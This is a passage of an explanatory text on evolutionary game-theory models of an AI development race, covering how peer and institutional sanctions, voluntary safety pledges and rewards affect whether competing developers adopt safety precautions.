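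The last row of the table is the payoff boundary, and equal cuts in speed cannot lower the figure any further. If a punishment stops both developers, neither wins a prize from the other, so each strategy's payoff depends only on races against its own kind. Comparing those payoffs gives the payoff boundary. Such a punishment therefore favours safety throughout the dilemma zone and does not change the outcome in the innovation zone.

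Han and colleagues contrast this with ordinary social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where punishment promotes cooperation only if the punisher loses much less than the wrongdoer. They conclude that in the race, strong punishment can improve safety even when it is very inefficient.

That conclusion needs a qualification, because the formula compares two takeovers without showing whether either is likely. Suppose the cuts are 1 and the disaster risk is 0.7, above the table's boundary of 0.60. A lone punisher in an unsafe population gives up all its progress, still pays for precautions and loses about 1 per round, while the unsafe teams earn about 23. Punishers earn more than unsafe teams only when they number more than about 40 of the 100 teams, which almost never happens if teams reliably copy success. At an intensity of selection of 1, Han and colleagues find that unsafe play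 remains common in a large part of the dilemma zone with these cuts. Even with weak selection of 0.01, the population at a risk of 0.7 would be unsafe about 95 per cent of the time.

A peer sanction in this model therefore works reliably only if it is cheap for the punisher, and a cheap, strong one over-regulates.

### When an institution does the punishing

An institution can reduce the speed of unsafe developers without any loss to safe ones. Han and colleagues present this case through simulations, but their payoffs also lead to a formula, by the same method that produced the imitation boundary. Let $v = s - s_\beta$ be the speed of an unsafe developer after the cut, leaving out the small income from each round.

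If $v$ is greater than 1, the unsafe developer still beats a safe rival. The calculation is the one for a race without sanctions, with $v$ in place of $s$, so unsafe play spreads more easily up to a disaster risk of

$$1 - \frac{1}{3(s - s_\beta)}.$$

If $v$ is less than 1, a safe developer wins against an unsafe rival and earns $\frac{B}{W}$ per round, and it earns $\frac{B}{2W}$ against another safe developer. An unsafe developer earns nothing against a safe rival and $(1-p_r)\frac{vB}{2W}$ against another unsafe one. In units of $\frac{B}{2W}$, these payoffs add up to 3 for safe play and $(1-p_r)v$, which is below 1, for unsafe play. Safe play therefore has the advantage at every level of risk, even if skipping precautions is harmless.

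At a speed advantage of 1.5, an institution that gradually increases the cut lowers the boundary from 0.78 to 0.73 with a cut of 0.25, and to 0.70 with a cut of 0.4. Just below a cut of 0.5 the boundary is 0.67. Just above it, unsafe play has lost its advantage everywhere. The boundary that would serve the racers best is 0.33, and no single cut produces it. (A cut of exactly 0.5 gives a tie if it applies from the start. If the institution reacts only after the first round, the unsafe developer wins by half a step.)

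Speed cuts that are too small to change behaviour still lower the racers' payoffs. With a cut of 0.4, unsafe developers move at 1.1 and two of them earn $57(1-p_r)$ each, compared with $77(1-p_r)$ without a sanction. At a risk of 0.6, unsafe play still spreads, and the racers earn 22.8 per round instead of 30.8. At a risk of 0.2, they earn 45.6, which is less than they would earn if they were unsafe without a sanction or if all were safe. A moderate penalty can therefore be worse for the racers than no penalty or a severe one.

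The effect of a given cut also changes with the speed advantage, which differs from one technology to another.

| Speed advantage $s$ | Best boundary for the racers | Unsafe play spreads up to, without a sanction | With a cut of 0.5 | With a cut of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.73 | at no risk | at no risk |
| 1.75 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.73 | at no risk |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
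| 5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Cutting every unsafe developer's speed by 1 over-regulates when the speed advantage is below 2 and does little when the advantage is large. Halving the cut to 0.5 narrows the range in which it over-regulates but makes it less effective in the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues report the same trade-off in simulations with both cuts. The charts in Han's overview also show unconditional sanctions reducing unsafe play in the dilemma zone and suppressing it in the innovation zone.

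For technologies in which cutting corners more than triples the speed of development, removing two-thirds of the unsafe developer's speed, so that $3(s - s_\beta) = s$, puts the boundary in the right place. An institution could set this penalty from the speed advantage alone, without knowing the disaster risk. But the penalty would still slow the racers throughout the race. At a speed advantage of 4 and a risk of 0.5, unsafe development is the better choice for the group and would still spread, but the racers would earn about 34 per round instead of 101.

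### Does punishment slow progress?

A sanction lengthens any race in the model, but populations do not settle into the slowest races. The table gives the number of rounds until a developer finishes when the speed advantage is 1.5.

| Developers in the race | Their speeds | Rounds until somebody finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Two unsafe, no sanction | 1.5 and 1.5 | 67 |
| Two safe, or two punishers | 1 and 1 | 100 |
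| Safe and unsafe, institutional cut of 1 | 1 and 0.5 | 100 |
| Punisher and unsafe, cuts of 0.3 and 1 | 0.7 and 0.5 | 142 |
| Punisher and unsafe, cuts of 1 and 1 | 0 and 0.5 | 198 |
| Two unsafe, institutional cut of 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 200 |

The races of 142 and 200 rounds occur while there are still unsafe developers to punish. Once a strong sanction has worked, nobody plays UNSAFE, no one is penalised, and races take 100 rounds, which is 50% longer than races between unpunished unsafe developers. If the sanction fails to change behaviour, the slowdown from punishment is permanent. Two unsafe developers who never respond to an institutional cut of 1 take three times as long to finish as they would without it.

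Longer races can still bring faster progress, because unsafe developers can lose the prizes they have won. In 1,000 rounds, a pair of unsafe developers can run 15 races and a pair of safe ones can run 10. At a disaster risk of 0.2, the unsafe pair keeps 12 of its 15 prizes on average, so a sanction that makes both developers safe leaves the pair with two fewer prizes. At a risk of 0.6, the unsafe pair keeps only 6, so the same sanction leaves the pair with four more. This comparison, like the model's per-round payoffs, assumes that a new race starts whenever one ends.

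Punishing unsafe developers only in the dilemma zone would avoid over-regulation, but the regulator would have to identify that zone before the race starts. Han and colleagues suggest that the unconditional sanction can also be read as an agreement to play SAFE that every developer in the model has accepted, with no option to decline.

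## How a voluntary pledge changes the race

A mandatory agreement penalises unsafe work even in races where the developers gain from working unsafely. In their paper on voluntary commitments, Han and colleagues add a stage before the race in which each developer can accept or refuse a safety pledge. The penalty is still a cut in speed, but it applies only to developers who sign the pledge and then break it.

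The idea of a voluntary pledge comes from earlier work on cooperation. In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013), one player in a prisoner's dilemma can propose a deal, pay the cost of arranging it, and collect compensation if the partner accepts and then defects. If the partner refuses, the two do not play. A developer can't keep its rivals out of an AI race, so if one refuses a pledge in the race model, the race goes ahead without it.

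### The rules of the pledge

Before the race, each of the two developers signs or declines a pledge to play SAFE in every round. The pledge takes effect only if both sign. A peer or institutional sanction then slows any signer who plays UNSAFE. A developer who declines can play UNSAFE without penalty.

Signing may also have a cost, since a signer gives up other options. Han and colleagues write this cost as $\epsilon$ per round but do not list a value for it among their parameters. The calculations below assume that it applies only if the pledge stands. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021) uses the same rule in a related model of agreements to cooperate.

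The race model has five strategies.

| Strategy | Signs? | Play if the pledge stands | Play if there is no pledge | Punishes a cheater? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient signer (AS-in) | Yes | SAFE | UNSAFE | No |
| Punishing signer (PS) | Yes | SAFE | UNSAFE | Yes |
| Cheater (AU-in) | Yes | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | No |
| Safe non-signer (AS-out) | No | n/a | SAFE | No |
| Unsafe non-signer (AU-out) | No | n/a | UNSAFE | No |

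Lenient signers keep their word but leave the burden of punishing cheaters to others. Han and colleagues call unsafe non-signers honest, because they take risks openly, and call cheaters dishonest. When an institution does the punishing, the model includes only the four strategies other than punishing signers.

A company that signs a voluntary pledge promises to be safe only if its rival makes the same promise. Lenient and punishing signers both play UNSAFE against a rival that has declined to sign.

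Lawyers use the term soft law for codes of conduct and standards that organisations adopt voluntarily and governments do not directly enforce. The modelled pledge is voluntary to join but enforceable afterwards, which Han and colleagues regard as closer to ordinary law. Without a pledge, a punisher in the race could profit by slowing down safe rivals too. According to the 2013 paper on agreements, a prior deal rules this out because only players who accepted it can be punished for breaking it.

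### Why signing matches the racers' interest

Han and colleagues study the pledge through simulations, but their payoffs also imply a simple condition for signing to spread. Suppose a population contains only signers who keep the pledge and unsafe non-signers. With the running example's values, and with $p$ again as the chance of avoiding disaster, the payoffs per round are as follows.

| Own strategy | Rival signs and keeps the pledge | Rival is an unsafe non-signer |
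|---|---|---|
| Signer who keeps the pledge | $51 - \epsilon$ | $77p$ |
| Unsafe non-signer | $77p$ | $77p$ |

Unless both developers sign, both play UNSAFE and earn $77p$. The risk-dominance test therefore compares $51 - \epsilon + 77p$ with $77p + 77p$, and signing spreads more easily exactly when

$$51 - \epsilon > 77p.$$

The left-hand side is what each developer earns when everyone signs and keeps the pledge, and the right-hand side is what each earns when everyone skips precautions. Signing therefore spreads when it makes the developers better off as a group. In terms of the disaster risk $p_r$, the condition is $p_r > 0.338 + \epsilon/77$. When signing is free ($\epsilon = 0$), the threshold is the payoff boundary, 0.338.

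Without a pledge, safety spreads by imitation only when the risk is above 0.775, because an unsafe developer earns $152.4p$ whenever it meets a safe one. A signer never plays SAFE against a developer that has declined the pledge, so an unsafe non-signer can't earn that payoff from it. When developers of these two kinds race, either both are safe or both are unsafe.

At a disaster risk of 0.2, a lone non-signer among signers earns 61.6 in every race, while the signers earn about 51. Other teams copy the non-signer, the pledge disappears, and the population earns 61.6, which a uniform penalty would have prevented. At a risk of 0.6, two signers earn 51 each and everyone else earns 30.8, so teams copy the signers.

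The first signer in an unsafe population has nobody to make a pledge with, so it earns the same as everyone else and can spread only by chance. Once there are two signers, they gain whenever they meet. At a risk of 0.6, with free signing and an intensity of selection of 1, a single signer converts the whole population about 26 per cent of the time. A single non-signer practically never converts a population of signers.

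Signing spreads only when the risk is above a threshold, and a higher signing cost raises that threshold. The threshold is 0.35 at a cost of 1 per round, 0.40 at 5, and 0.47 at 10. At a cost of about 34, two-thirds of what a safe pair earns, the pledge would spread only at risks where safety would spread without it.

Neither a regulator nor the teams need to know the disaster risk or the speed advantage for the pledge to work. Teams copy whoever earns more, and average earnings already reflect the losses from disasters. Han and colleagues see this as the pledge's main attraction. But it depends on teams running many races and comparing the results. Companies deciding whether to sign before the first race of its kind would have to guess the risk, as a regulator would, and if they guessed too low they would decline a pledge they needed.

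### What the simulations show

Han and colleagues ran the five-strategy model for 100 teams at every level of disaster risk. They used the same two peer sanctions as in the runs without a pledge. One cut the sanctioning team's speed by 0.3 and its target's by 1, and the other cut both teams' speeds by 1.

With either sanction, unsafe non-signers dominate in the innovation zone, where the risk is low. Punishing signers dominate in the first part of the dilemma zone, and safe non-signers dominate in the rest of it and in the compliance zone. Han and colleagues do not explain why safe non-signers do so well at high risk. The result is unexpected under the risk-dominance test, in which a punishing signer scores 66.2 and a safe non-signer 51.6 at a risk of 0.9 with free signing. The discrepancy matters little for safety, since a population made up entirely of either type plays SAFE in every race.

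Compared with the uniform penalty in Han and colleagues' paper on incentives, adding the pledge removes the over-regulation that a penalty causes in the innovation zone when it is cheap to impose. It also reduces the unsafe play that remains in the dilemma zone when the penalty is costly to impose.

The table shows how large these differences are at two levels of risk. It gives the share of time the whole population plays SAFE, calculated from the model's payoffs with free signing and an intensity of selection of 1.

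| Disaster risk | Speed lost by the punisher and by the punished | Penalty on every unsafe developer | Penalty only on signers who cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 and 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 1 and 1 | under 1% | under 1% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 and 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 1 and 1 | under 1% | 33% |

When punishing takes little from the punisher's own payoff, the pledge does not improve safety at a risk of 0.6, where the uniform penalty already works. It helps at a risk of 0.2, where it leaves the racers free to take the risk. When punishing takes a lot from the punisher's payoff, the pledge helps at a risk of 0.6 instead, but the population still spends two-thirds of its time unsafe when signing is free.

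Teams spend nearly all of that unsafe time cheating, by signing the pledge and then breaking it. A lone signer that punishes cheaters can't spread among them, because punishing them halts its own progress. Before the population can return to safety, cheaters have to stop signing. Signers who keep their word can then spread among the non-signers. When signing is free, a cheater among cheaters earns exactly what a non-signer earns, so teams stop signing only by chance.

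A small signing cost speeds this up. If signing costs 1 per round, a team surrounded by cheaters saves money by declining, and the share of time spent in safe play rises from 33 to about 94 per cent. If signers had to pay even when the rival declined, however, the first signer in an unsafe population would lose money by signing, and the share would be only about half. Han and colleagues do not report the signing cost they used, so it is hard to tell how much their result with expensive punishment depends on it.

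The study also varied both speed cuts at four levels of risk. At a risk of 0.6, unsafe play was less common with the pledge than without it for most combinations of cuts. At 0.75 and 0.9, safe play was dominant with or without the pledge. In the innovation zone, punishment that slowed the target a lot and the punisher only a little led to over-regulation, but not when developers could decline the pledge.

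Institutional sanctions gave similar results. With a cut of 1, the pledge reduced unsafe play in the dilemma zone and left the innovation zone alone. With a cut of 0.5, the improvement in the dilemma zone was smaller. *Voluntary safety pledges overcome over-regulation dilemma in AI development*, a short conference summary by Han, Santos and colleagues, compares the three policies across a range of speed advantages and risks. Both the uniform penalty and the pledge reduced unsafe play in the dilemma zone, but only the uniform penalty also suppressed it in the innovation zone.

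The main runs use an intensity of selection of 1, and Han and colleagues report the same pattern at 0.1 and 10. The pattern must hold for signers against unsafe non-signers, because the risk-dominance test gives the same result at any intensity. Weaker selection makes takeovers rarer, though. At a risk of 0.6, a single signer converts an unsafe population about 10 per cent of the time at an intensity of 0.1, compared with 26 per cent at an intensity of 1.

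### Removing one ingredient at a time

The result depends on signers knowing who else has signed, being free to race against those who haven't, and cheaters facing some penalty. Each of these conditions can be removed separately.

If signers can't tell who else has signed, they have to treat every rival alike. If they play SAFE with everyone, unsafe non-signers beat them and earn $152.4p$ each time, as in the race without a pledge. If they play UNSAFE with everyone, signing has changed nothing. Partial knowledge gives results in between. Suppose that signing is free and that a signer mistakes a non-signer for a fellow signer with probability $m$, and so plays SAFE and loses the race. Signing then spreads more easily than unsafe refusal when

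$$p_r > 1 - \frac{51 + 0.6m}{77 + 152.4m}.$$

If signers never mistake a non-signer for a signer, the threshold is 0.34. It rises to 0.45 if they mistake one non-signer in ten and 0.56 if they mistake one in four, and returns to 0.775 if they mistake all of them. A public register of signatories would therefore lower the threshold substantially in this model, even before anyone punished a cheater.

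The pledge's effect also depends on signers being free to skip precautions when the rival declines to sign. If all signers played SAFE regardless, the threshold would again be 0.775, this time because non-signers could exploit signers who knew they had not signed. Han and colleagues tested a variant in which one kind of signer plays SAFE with or without a pledge, and safety outcomes were similar in all three zones. However, the punishing signers in that variant still play UNSAFE against non-signers, which Han and colleagues credit with driving out the unsafe non-signers in the dilemma zone.

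This behaviour is also hard to maintain in the population. When everybody signs, nobody sees what a team would do without a pledge, so teams that would play SAFE anyway can multiply by chance until non-signers can easily beat them. Han examined the same problem in a prisoner's dilemma with eight strategies. Without mistakes, no strategy was evolutionarily stable, meaning able to resist every newcomer. When players sometimes signed or declined by accident, one cooperative strategy could be stable. It signs, keeps its word, and defects if no agreement forms. The accidents sometimes leave players without an agreement, and those who cooperate anyway do worse.

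Racing against every non-signer can also leave both developers worse off, because at high levels of risk, whether a developer has signed doesn't reliably predict whether it will develop safely. At a risk of 0.9, a signer who meets a safe non-signer plays UNSAFE, wins, and earns 15.2 on average, while its rival earns 0.6. If the signer had stayed SAFE, both would have earned 51. A signer would do better to base its choice on whether its rival was developing safely, if it could find out.

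Without the penalty, a cheater signs, waits for its rival to play SAFE and takes the whole prize. Honest signers and cheaters both pay the signing cost, so it does not affect which of them does better. Cheating spreads more easily than honest signing up to a risk of 0.775. At a risk of 0.6, with free signing and an intensity of selection of 1, the population spends about 95 per cent of its time with every team signing and cheating, and only about 1 per cent playing SAFE.

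Flores and Han (2024), in *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, found something similar in a different game. Five players each decide whether to pay into a common pool, which grows by a fixed factor and is then shared equally. Players can first promise to contribute, and the promise binds if the number of signers reaches a threshold. Without penalties or rewards, promises barely changed cooperation at any threshold except three signers out of five. At higher thresholds, all the surviving players were signers, but many of them did not contribute.

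### When there are more than two racers

Han and colleagues leave pledges among three or more developers to future work, although they expect the same qualitative conclusions. In their two-player model, a pledge stands only when all parties agree. The analysis below extends that rule to $N$ developers, using the payoffs from their earlier analysis of races between several teams.

Under a unanimity rule, if all $N$ developers sign and keep the pledge, they earn what an all-safe group earns. If even one declines, the pledge lapses and they all play UNSAFE, so the developer who declined gains no advantage over the others. Signing is therefore worthwhile when the risk is above the payoff boundary, $1 - 1/s$, which is the same for any number of racers. This is a large improvement on a race without a pledge, where safe play among five teams spreads by itself only above a risk of 0.94.

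The drawback is that one refusal voids the pledge for everybody. If each developer independently has a 90 per cent chance of signing, all the developers in a race of five will sign about 59 per cent of the time, and all those in a race of ten about 35 per cent of the time. Even when signing would benefit all of them, one developer that misjudges the risk or objects to the wording returns the whole field to unsafe development.

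Signing is less likely to catch on in races with more teams. When half of a population of 100 teams are signers, a signer's only rival in a two-team race is also a signer about half the time. In a five-team race, all four rivals are signers only about 6 per cent of the time, and in a ten-team race all nine are signers about once in 800 races. At a risk of 0.6, with free signing and an intensity of selection of 1, a single signer converts an unsafe population about 3 per cent of the time in five-team races, compared with 26 per cent in two-team races.

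One remedy is to let the pledge take effect with fewer signatures. Flores and Han note that most international agreements, especially global treaties, can enter into force before all the negotiating countries have joined. In their public goods game, cooperation was most widespread when the pledge needed four or five signers out of five and penalties were strong. With weaker penalties, intermediate thresholds sustained some cooperation.

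Those results don't carry over easily to a short race. A player who stays out of a public goods game only shares the benefit of the others' contributions, whereas the winner of the race takes the whole prize. Suppose that five developers are racing and a pledge takes effect with four signatures. The fifth developer can decline, play UNSAFE against four rivals who have bound themselves to play SAFE, and earn $150(1-p_r)$ per round from the prize. It would earn 20 by signing, so it earns more by declining unless the disaster risk $p_r$ is above about 0.87. Below that risk, every developer would like to be the one who declines. Requiring all five signatures avoids this problem but lets any one developer block the pledge.

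### Assumptions that the pledge depends on

In the model, a signer always sees that its rival has broken the pledge. Real safety work happens mostly inside companies, so a rival may never find out about a breach. Suppose that a punishing signer either notices a breach after the first round or never notices it, and that punishing cuts the signer's own speed by only 0.3 and the cheater's by 1. At a risk of 0.6, honest signing spreads more easily than cheating only if the chance of noticing is above about 31 per cent. At a risk of 0.35, where cheating is less dangerous for the cheater, the chance has to exceed about 58 per cent. Han and colleagues found similarly in their 2013 paper that if cheaters sometimes get away with it, the compensation multiplied by the chance of collecting it has to be large enough.

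The published results also cover only short races. In a long race, two signers earn $1 - \epsilon$ per round from the market and two unsafe developers earn $2p$. Signing would still spread when it benefited the racers, which would require a risk above 0.5 if signing were free. A signing cost of 1 per round is trivial compared with a large prize, but in a long race it would use up everything a safe developer earns, so nobody would gain by signing at any level of risk.

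The model also covers only races in which the prize goes to whoever finishes first, whether or not they followed the precautions. Han and colleagues contrast this with vaccine development, where a company must show regulators that its product is safe before selling it. A company that skipped trials could finish first and still earn nothing. They suggest that the model would need a new parameter for such races, because the prize would depend on how safely the winner had worked. The same would apply to AI products that need approval before sale.

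All developers in the model start level, gain the same speed from cutting corners and face the same risk. The pledge can fail if one developer is so far ahead that its rival loses whenever both work at the same speed. At a risk of 0.4, the leader earns 101 per round if both sign and about 91 if neither does, so it wants the pledge. The rival loses the prize either way and earns 1 per round from the market if both sign and 1.2 if neither does, so it declines, and both companies skip precautions. The leader could solve this by paying the rival a little more than 0.2 per round to sign, but the model has no such payments.

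## Peer penalties, institutional penalties and rewards compared

A safety pledge restrains developers only if breaking it leaves them worse off than keeping it. The slowdown needed to deter cheating depends on whether the penalty comes from the cheated rival, which also slows itself down by imposing it, or from an institution outside the race. Han's group has also modelled rewards, which speed up safe developers instead of slowing unsafe ones.

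### How much speed a penalty must take away

While an honest signer completes one step, a cheater completes $s$, so cheating gains $s - 1$ steps per round. If an institution cuts the cheater's speed by $s_\beta$ and leaves the honest signer alone, the honest signer finishes first when

$$s_\beta > s - 1.$$

At a speed advantage of 1.5, the cut has to exceed 0.5. A uniform penalty above 0.5 also makes safe play spread, whatever the level of risk.

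A rival who punishes gives up $s_\alpha$ of its own speed, so it finishes first only when

$$s_\beta - s_\alpha > s - 1,$$

which is also the condition for a punisher in a race without pledges. If punishing costs 0.3 steps per round, the cut has to exceed 0.8. If punishing costs a full step, the punisher stops moving and cannot win however hard it hits the cheater.

Han and colleagues simulated two peer sanctions with the pledge, one on each side of this line. Both take one step per round from the cheater. The table shows the consequences in earnings per round when the speed advantage is 1.5, the disaster risk is 0.6 and signing is free.

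| | Punishing costs 0.3 | Punishing costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheater's loss minus punisher's loss (must exceed 0.5) | 0.7 | 0 |
| Punisher's speed | 0.7 | 0 |
| Cheater's speed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Winner | Punisher, after 142 rounds | Cheater, after 198 rounds |
| Punisher's earnings against a cheater | 71.5 | −1 |
| Cheater's earnings against a punisher | 1.7 | 21.8 |
| Earnings of each of two punishers | 51 | 51 |
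| Earnings of each of two cheaters | 30.8 | 30.8 |

When punishing costs 0.3, punishers take over a population of cheaters as easily as they take over unsafe developers in a race without pledges.

When punishing costs 1, whichever strategy is already common has the advantage. A lone cheater among punishers earns 21.8 while the punishers earn about 51, so it soon disappears. A lone punisher can't spread among cheaters either, because punishers earn more than cheaters only when they make up more than half of the population. Costly punishment can therefore stop cheaters from spreading among punishers, but it can't remove them once they are common.

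### Signers who never punish

They get in through the lenient signers, who keep the pledge but never punish anyone. Han and colleagues class these signers as second-order free-riders. In research on cooperation, a free-rider enjoys a common benefit without contributing to it, while a second-order free-rider contributes but leaves the punishing to others.

As long as nobody cheats, lenient and punishing signers earn the same 51 per round, so one lenient signer has a 1 in 100 chance of replacing a whole population of punishers by luck. If it does, a cheater earns 61 against lenient signers, who earn 51 from one another, and cheating takes over almost every time. When punishing sets the punisher back only a little, a punisher soon appears and reverses the takeover. When it sets the punisher back a full step, cheating persists until some teams happen to stop signing, so teams play safe only about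 a third of the time. If every honest signer punished, the same payoffs would lead teams to play safe practically all the time, even with the full-step setback.

Free-riding works differently in a race between two developers than in an ordinary public goods game. In a group that shares a common pool, one member's punishment protects everybody, so the others keep more of their payoff by leaving the punishing to that member. In a two-developer race, nobody else can punish the cheater. A lenient signer who meets a cheater earns 0.6, compared with 71.5 for a punisher when punishing reduces the punisher's own payoff only slightly. Even when that reduction is larger, a lenient signer gains only 1.6 per round by not punishing. Lenient signers spread mainly by chance, while there is nobody to punish.

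An institution removes the problem because honest signers no longer have to punish cheaters themselves. Even a signer that would never have punished a cheater now does better than one. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) explain more generally, in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, that an institution does not compete with the players, so more successful strategies cannot displace it. With the race payoffs, a cut of 1 and a disaster risk of 0.6, players choose safety more than 99 per cent of the time under an institution, compared with 33 per cent when rivals punish at a cost of 1.

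This result depends on assuming that the institution exists and costs nothing to run. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, point out that police and courts are expensive, so people can free-ride on paying for them too. In earlier models they cite, such systems rarely emerge in very large populations, even when participation is optional. In their own model, a matching fund got the system started by rewarding both cooperators and those who paid for the punishing body.

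People may still prefer an institution once they have to choose. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment in which most participants chose a paid third party over punishing one another when the system also punished cooperators who failed to support it. They did so although the third party cost money even when nobody defected. The race model has no rule for punishing such cooperators, but a pledge could include one by treating a signer who stops paying for enforcement as a cheater.

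Where no institution can penalize cheaters, Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a cheater's public reputation might serve as the penalty. That would help only if it slowed the cheater much more than it slowed the accuser.

### The same institutional penalty with and without a pledge

Han and colleagues found that, as with peer sanctions, a uniform penalty imposed by an institution over-regulated the innovation zone, while the pledge left that zone unchanged and made the dilemma zone safer. A cut of 0.5 had less effect in the dilemma zone than a cut of 1, with or without the pledge.

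Much of the difference between the two cuts comes from how strong a penalty must be to stop cheating. A cut of 1 stops cheating completely only when the speed advantage is below 2, and a cut of 0.5 only when it is below 1.5. Above those values, a cheater still beats an honest signer. The pledge still helps there, as the next table shows for a race in the dilemma zone with a speed advantage of 3 and a disaster risk of 0.75. The shares follow from the model's payoffs, with free signing, an intensity of selection of 1 and a cut that applies from the first round.

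| Institution's cut | Speed after the cut | Time spent in safe play, uniform penalty | Time spent in safe play, pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | under 1% | 15% |
| 1 | 2 | under 1% | 34% |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | over 99% | over 99% |

Under the pledge, cheaters still replace honest signers when the penalty is weak, but they earn less than developers who openly refuse to sign. With a cut of 1, two cheaters earn about 25 each per round, while two unsafe non-signers earn 38 each. Cheaters therefore leave the pledge, and honest signing can start again among the non-signers, since two honest signers earn 51 each. The population cycles through honest signing, cheating and refusal. Under the uniform penalty, unsafe developers cannot avoid the cut, so they stay unsafe and slow.

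A cut of 2.5 makes everyone safe under either policy at this level of risk. At a risk of 0.2, unsafe developers would earn about 122 each and safe ones 51. The uniform penalty still makes everyone safe, but nobody signs the pledge. An institution that knows roughly how much faster developers can go by cutting corners could therefore set a severe penalty for cheating without knowing the risk.

### Rewarding safe developers

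In a 2020 paper on incentives, Han and colleagues study rewards as well as punishments. They add a rewarder, who plays SAFE in every round and helps a rival that does the same. This help raises the rival's speed by $s_\beta$ and lowers the rewarder's by $s_\alpha$ from the next round on. A company might do this by sharing knowledge or staff with a safety-conscious competitor.

Two rewarders help each other, so each moves at $1 + s_\beta - s_\alpha$, and in a short race each earns that many times $\frac{B}{2W}$. Against an unsafe rival, a rewarder gives no help and loses, just as an always-safe developer would. An unsafe developer scores $(1-p_r)\frac{3sB}{2W}$ in the risk-dominance test, as before. Rewarders therefore spread more easily than unsafe developers when

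$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1 + s_\beta - s_\alpha}{3s}.$$

If a reward adds no more speed than the giver loses, the boundary is the same as under ordinary imitation, 0.78 at a speed advantage of 1.5. A reward that slows the giver by 0.3 and speeds up the recipient by 1 lowers the boundary to 0.62, and one that slows the giver by 1.5 and speeds up the recipient by 3 lowers it to 0.44. Punishment, by contrast, can help even when it slows the punisher as much as the target.

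Always-safe developers quickly replace rewarders because they free-ride, accepting the help and giving none back. If rewarding slows the rewarder by 0.3 and speeds up the recipient by 1, the always-safe developer moves at speed 2 and the rewarder at 0.7. The always-safe developer then wins the whole prize and earns about 201 per round, while the rewarder earns 1.

Rewards can still make the population safer, because rewarders sometimes replace unsafe developers when always-safe ones cannot. Always-safe developers then replace the rewarders, and the population stays safe until unsafe developers invade again. Han and colleagues call this a catalyst for safe behaviour.

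The table compares the effects of rewards and peer punishments of the same strength. It gives the share of time in which the population is unsafe at a disaster risk of 0.75. The shares are calculated from the model's payoffs with an intensity of selection of 0.01, which Han and colleagues use for most of their results on incentives. Without incentives, the share is 96 per cent.

| Speed that the giver loses | Speed that the receiver gains or loses | Unsafe with punishment | Unsafe with rewards |
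|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | under 1% | 46% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 31% | 20% |

In the second row, rewarders make up the population only about 0.2 per cent of the time, yet they cut unsafe play by more than three-quarters. This matches Han and colleagues' overall finding that punishment does at least as well as reward in the dilemma zone, except when rewarding slows the rewarder a lot but speeds up the recipient far more. Punishment that slows the punisher a lot brings both developers to a standstill, so it does little for a lone punisher. Rewards that slow the rewarder a lot hurt it only when the recipient doesn't reciprocate.

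The catalyst is unlikely to start working, because a lone rewarder in an unsafe population has nobody to reward and earns 0.6 per round while its rivals earn about 19. In the second row of the table, it converts the population about once in 134 attempts. At an intensity of selection of 0.1, it succeeds about once in 300 million. The share of time spent safe is a long-run average, and at that intensity the long run may be far too long to matter to a regulator.

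In the innovation zone, rewards leave the outcome unchanged. Rewarders hardly ever break into an unsafe population, and if they did, always-safe developers would replace them and unsafe developers would then replace the always-safe ones. Han and colleagues count this as an advantage over punishment, which can over-regulate there. However, once rewards exist, unsafe play is no longer the best outcome for the racers. With a cost of 0.3 and a gain of 1, two rewarders earn 86 each per round, more than two unsafe developers earn even at no risk. Because rewards fail to spread, they do no harm, but the racers miss an outcome better than either all-safe or all-unsafe development.

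In a population with both punishers and rewarders, punishers displace rewarders because punishers also accept help without returning it. Han and colleagues conclude that punishment is more likely to prevail when developers do the enforcing themselves.

An institution that paid for the extra speed would not face this problem. If it sped up every safe developer by more than $s - 1$, safe developers would win every race against unsafe ones, and safety would spread at any level of risk. At a speed advantage of 1.5, this would cause the racers almost no loss, because two safe developers would then move at least as fast as two unsafe ones. The race model doesn't include the cost to whoever funds the institution.

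Nguyen and colleagues do subtract the institution's spending when they measure welfare, though their model is a Prisoner's Dilemma without a race. Punishers, rewarders, plain cooperators and defectors compete, and an institution can support or penalise any of them. Peer punishment raised cooperation the most, but it always lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the target. Peer rewards were better for welfare. Supporting the players who punish or reward others improved both cooperation and welfare substantially, while supporting plain cooperators changed little. Penalising peer enforcers, as an institution might if it saw them as vigilantes, backfired. If these results carry over to races, a regulator would do better to back companies that report or help others than to subsidise safe work in general.

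### Paying developers to sign, or to keep their word

An institution with a limited budget can spend it on getting developers to sign a pledge or on making signers comply. Han analysed this choice in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, using a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma rather than a race. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

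Before playing, each player decides whether to sign an agreement to cooperate. If both sign, they share a joining cost $\epsilon$, which helps pay for the institution. The eight strategies come from three yes-or-no choices: whether to sign, whether to cooperate if the agreement stands, and whether to cooperate if it doesn't. The institution has a budget of $u$ per player. It can give a fraction $\alpha$ of this budget to everyone who signs, and it spends the rest either on rewarding signers who cooperate or on penalising signers who defect.

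If the institution spends its whole budget on compliance, honest signers have to do better than both cheaters and non-signers. They spread more easily than cheaters if $u$ is above 1, whether the institution uses rewards or penalties. Non-signers defect and earn 0 from one another, so an honest signer does better only if its income from the agreement is positive. With penalties that income is $1 - \epsilon/2$, so the joining cost $\epsilon$ must be below 2. With rewards it is $1 - \epsilon/2 + u$, so $\epsilon$ must be below $2(1 + u)$.

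| Budget per player | Highest joining cost with penalties | Highest joining cost with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |

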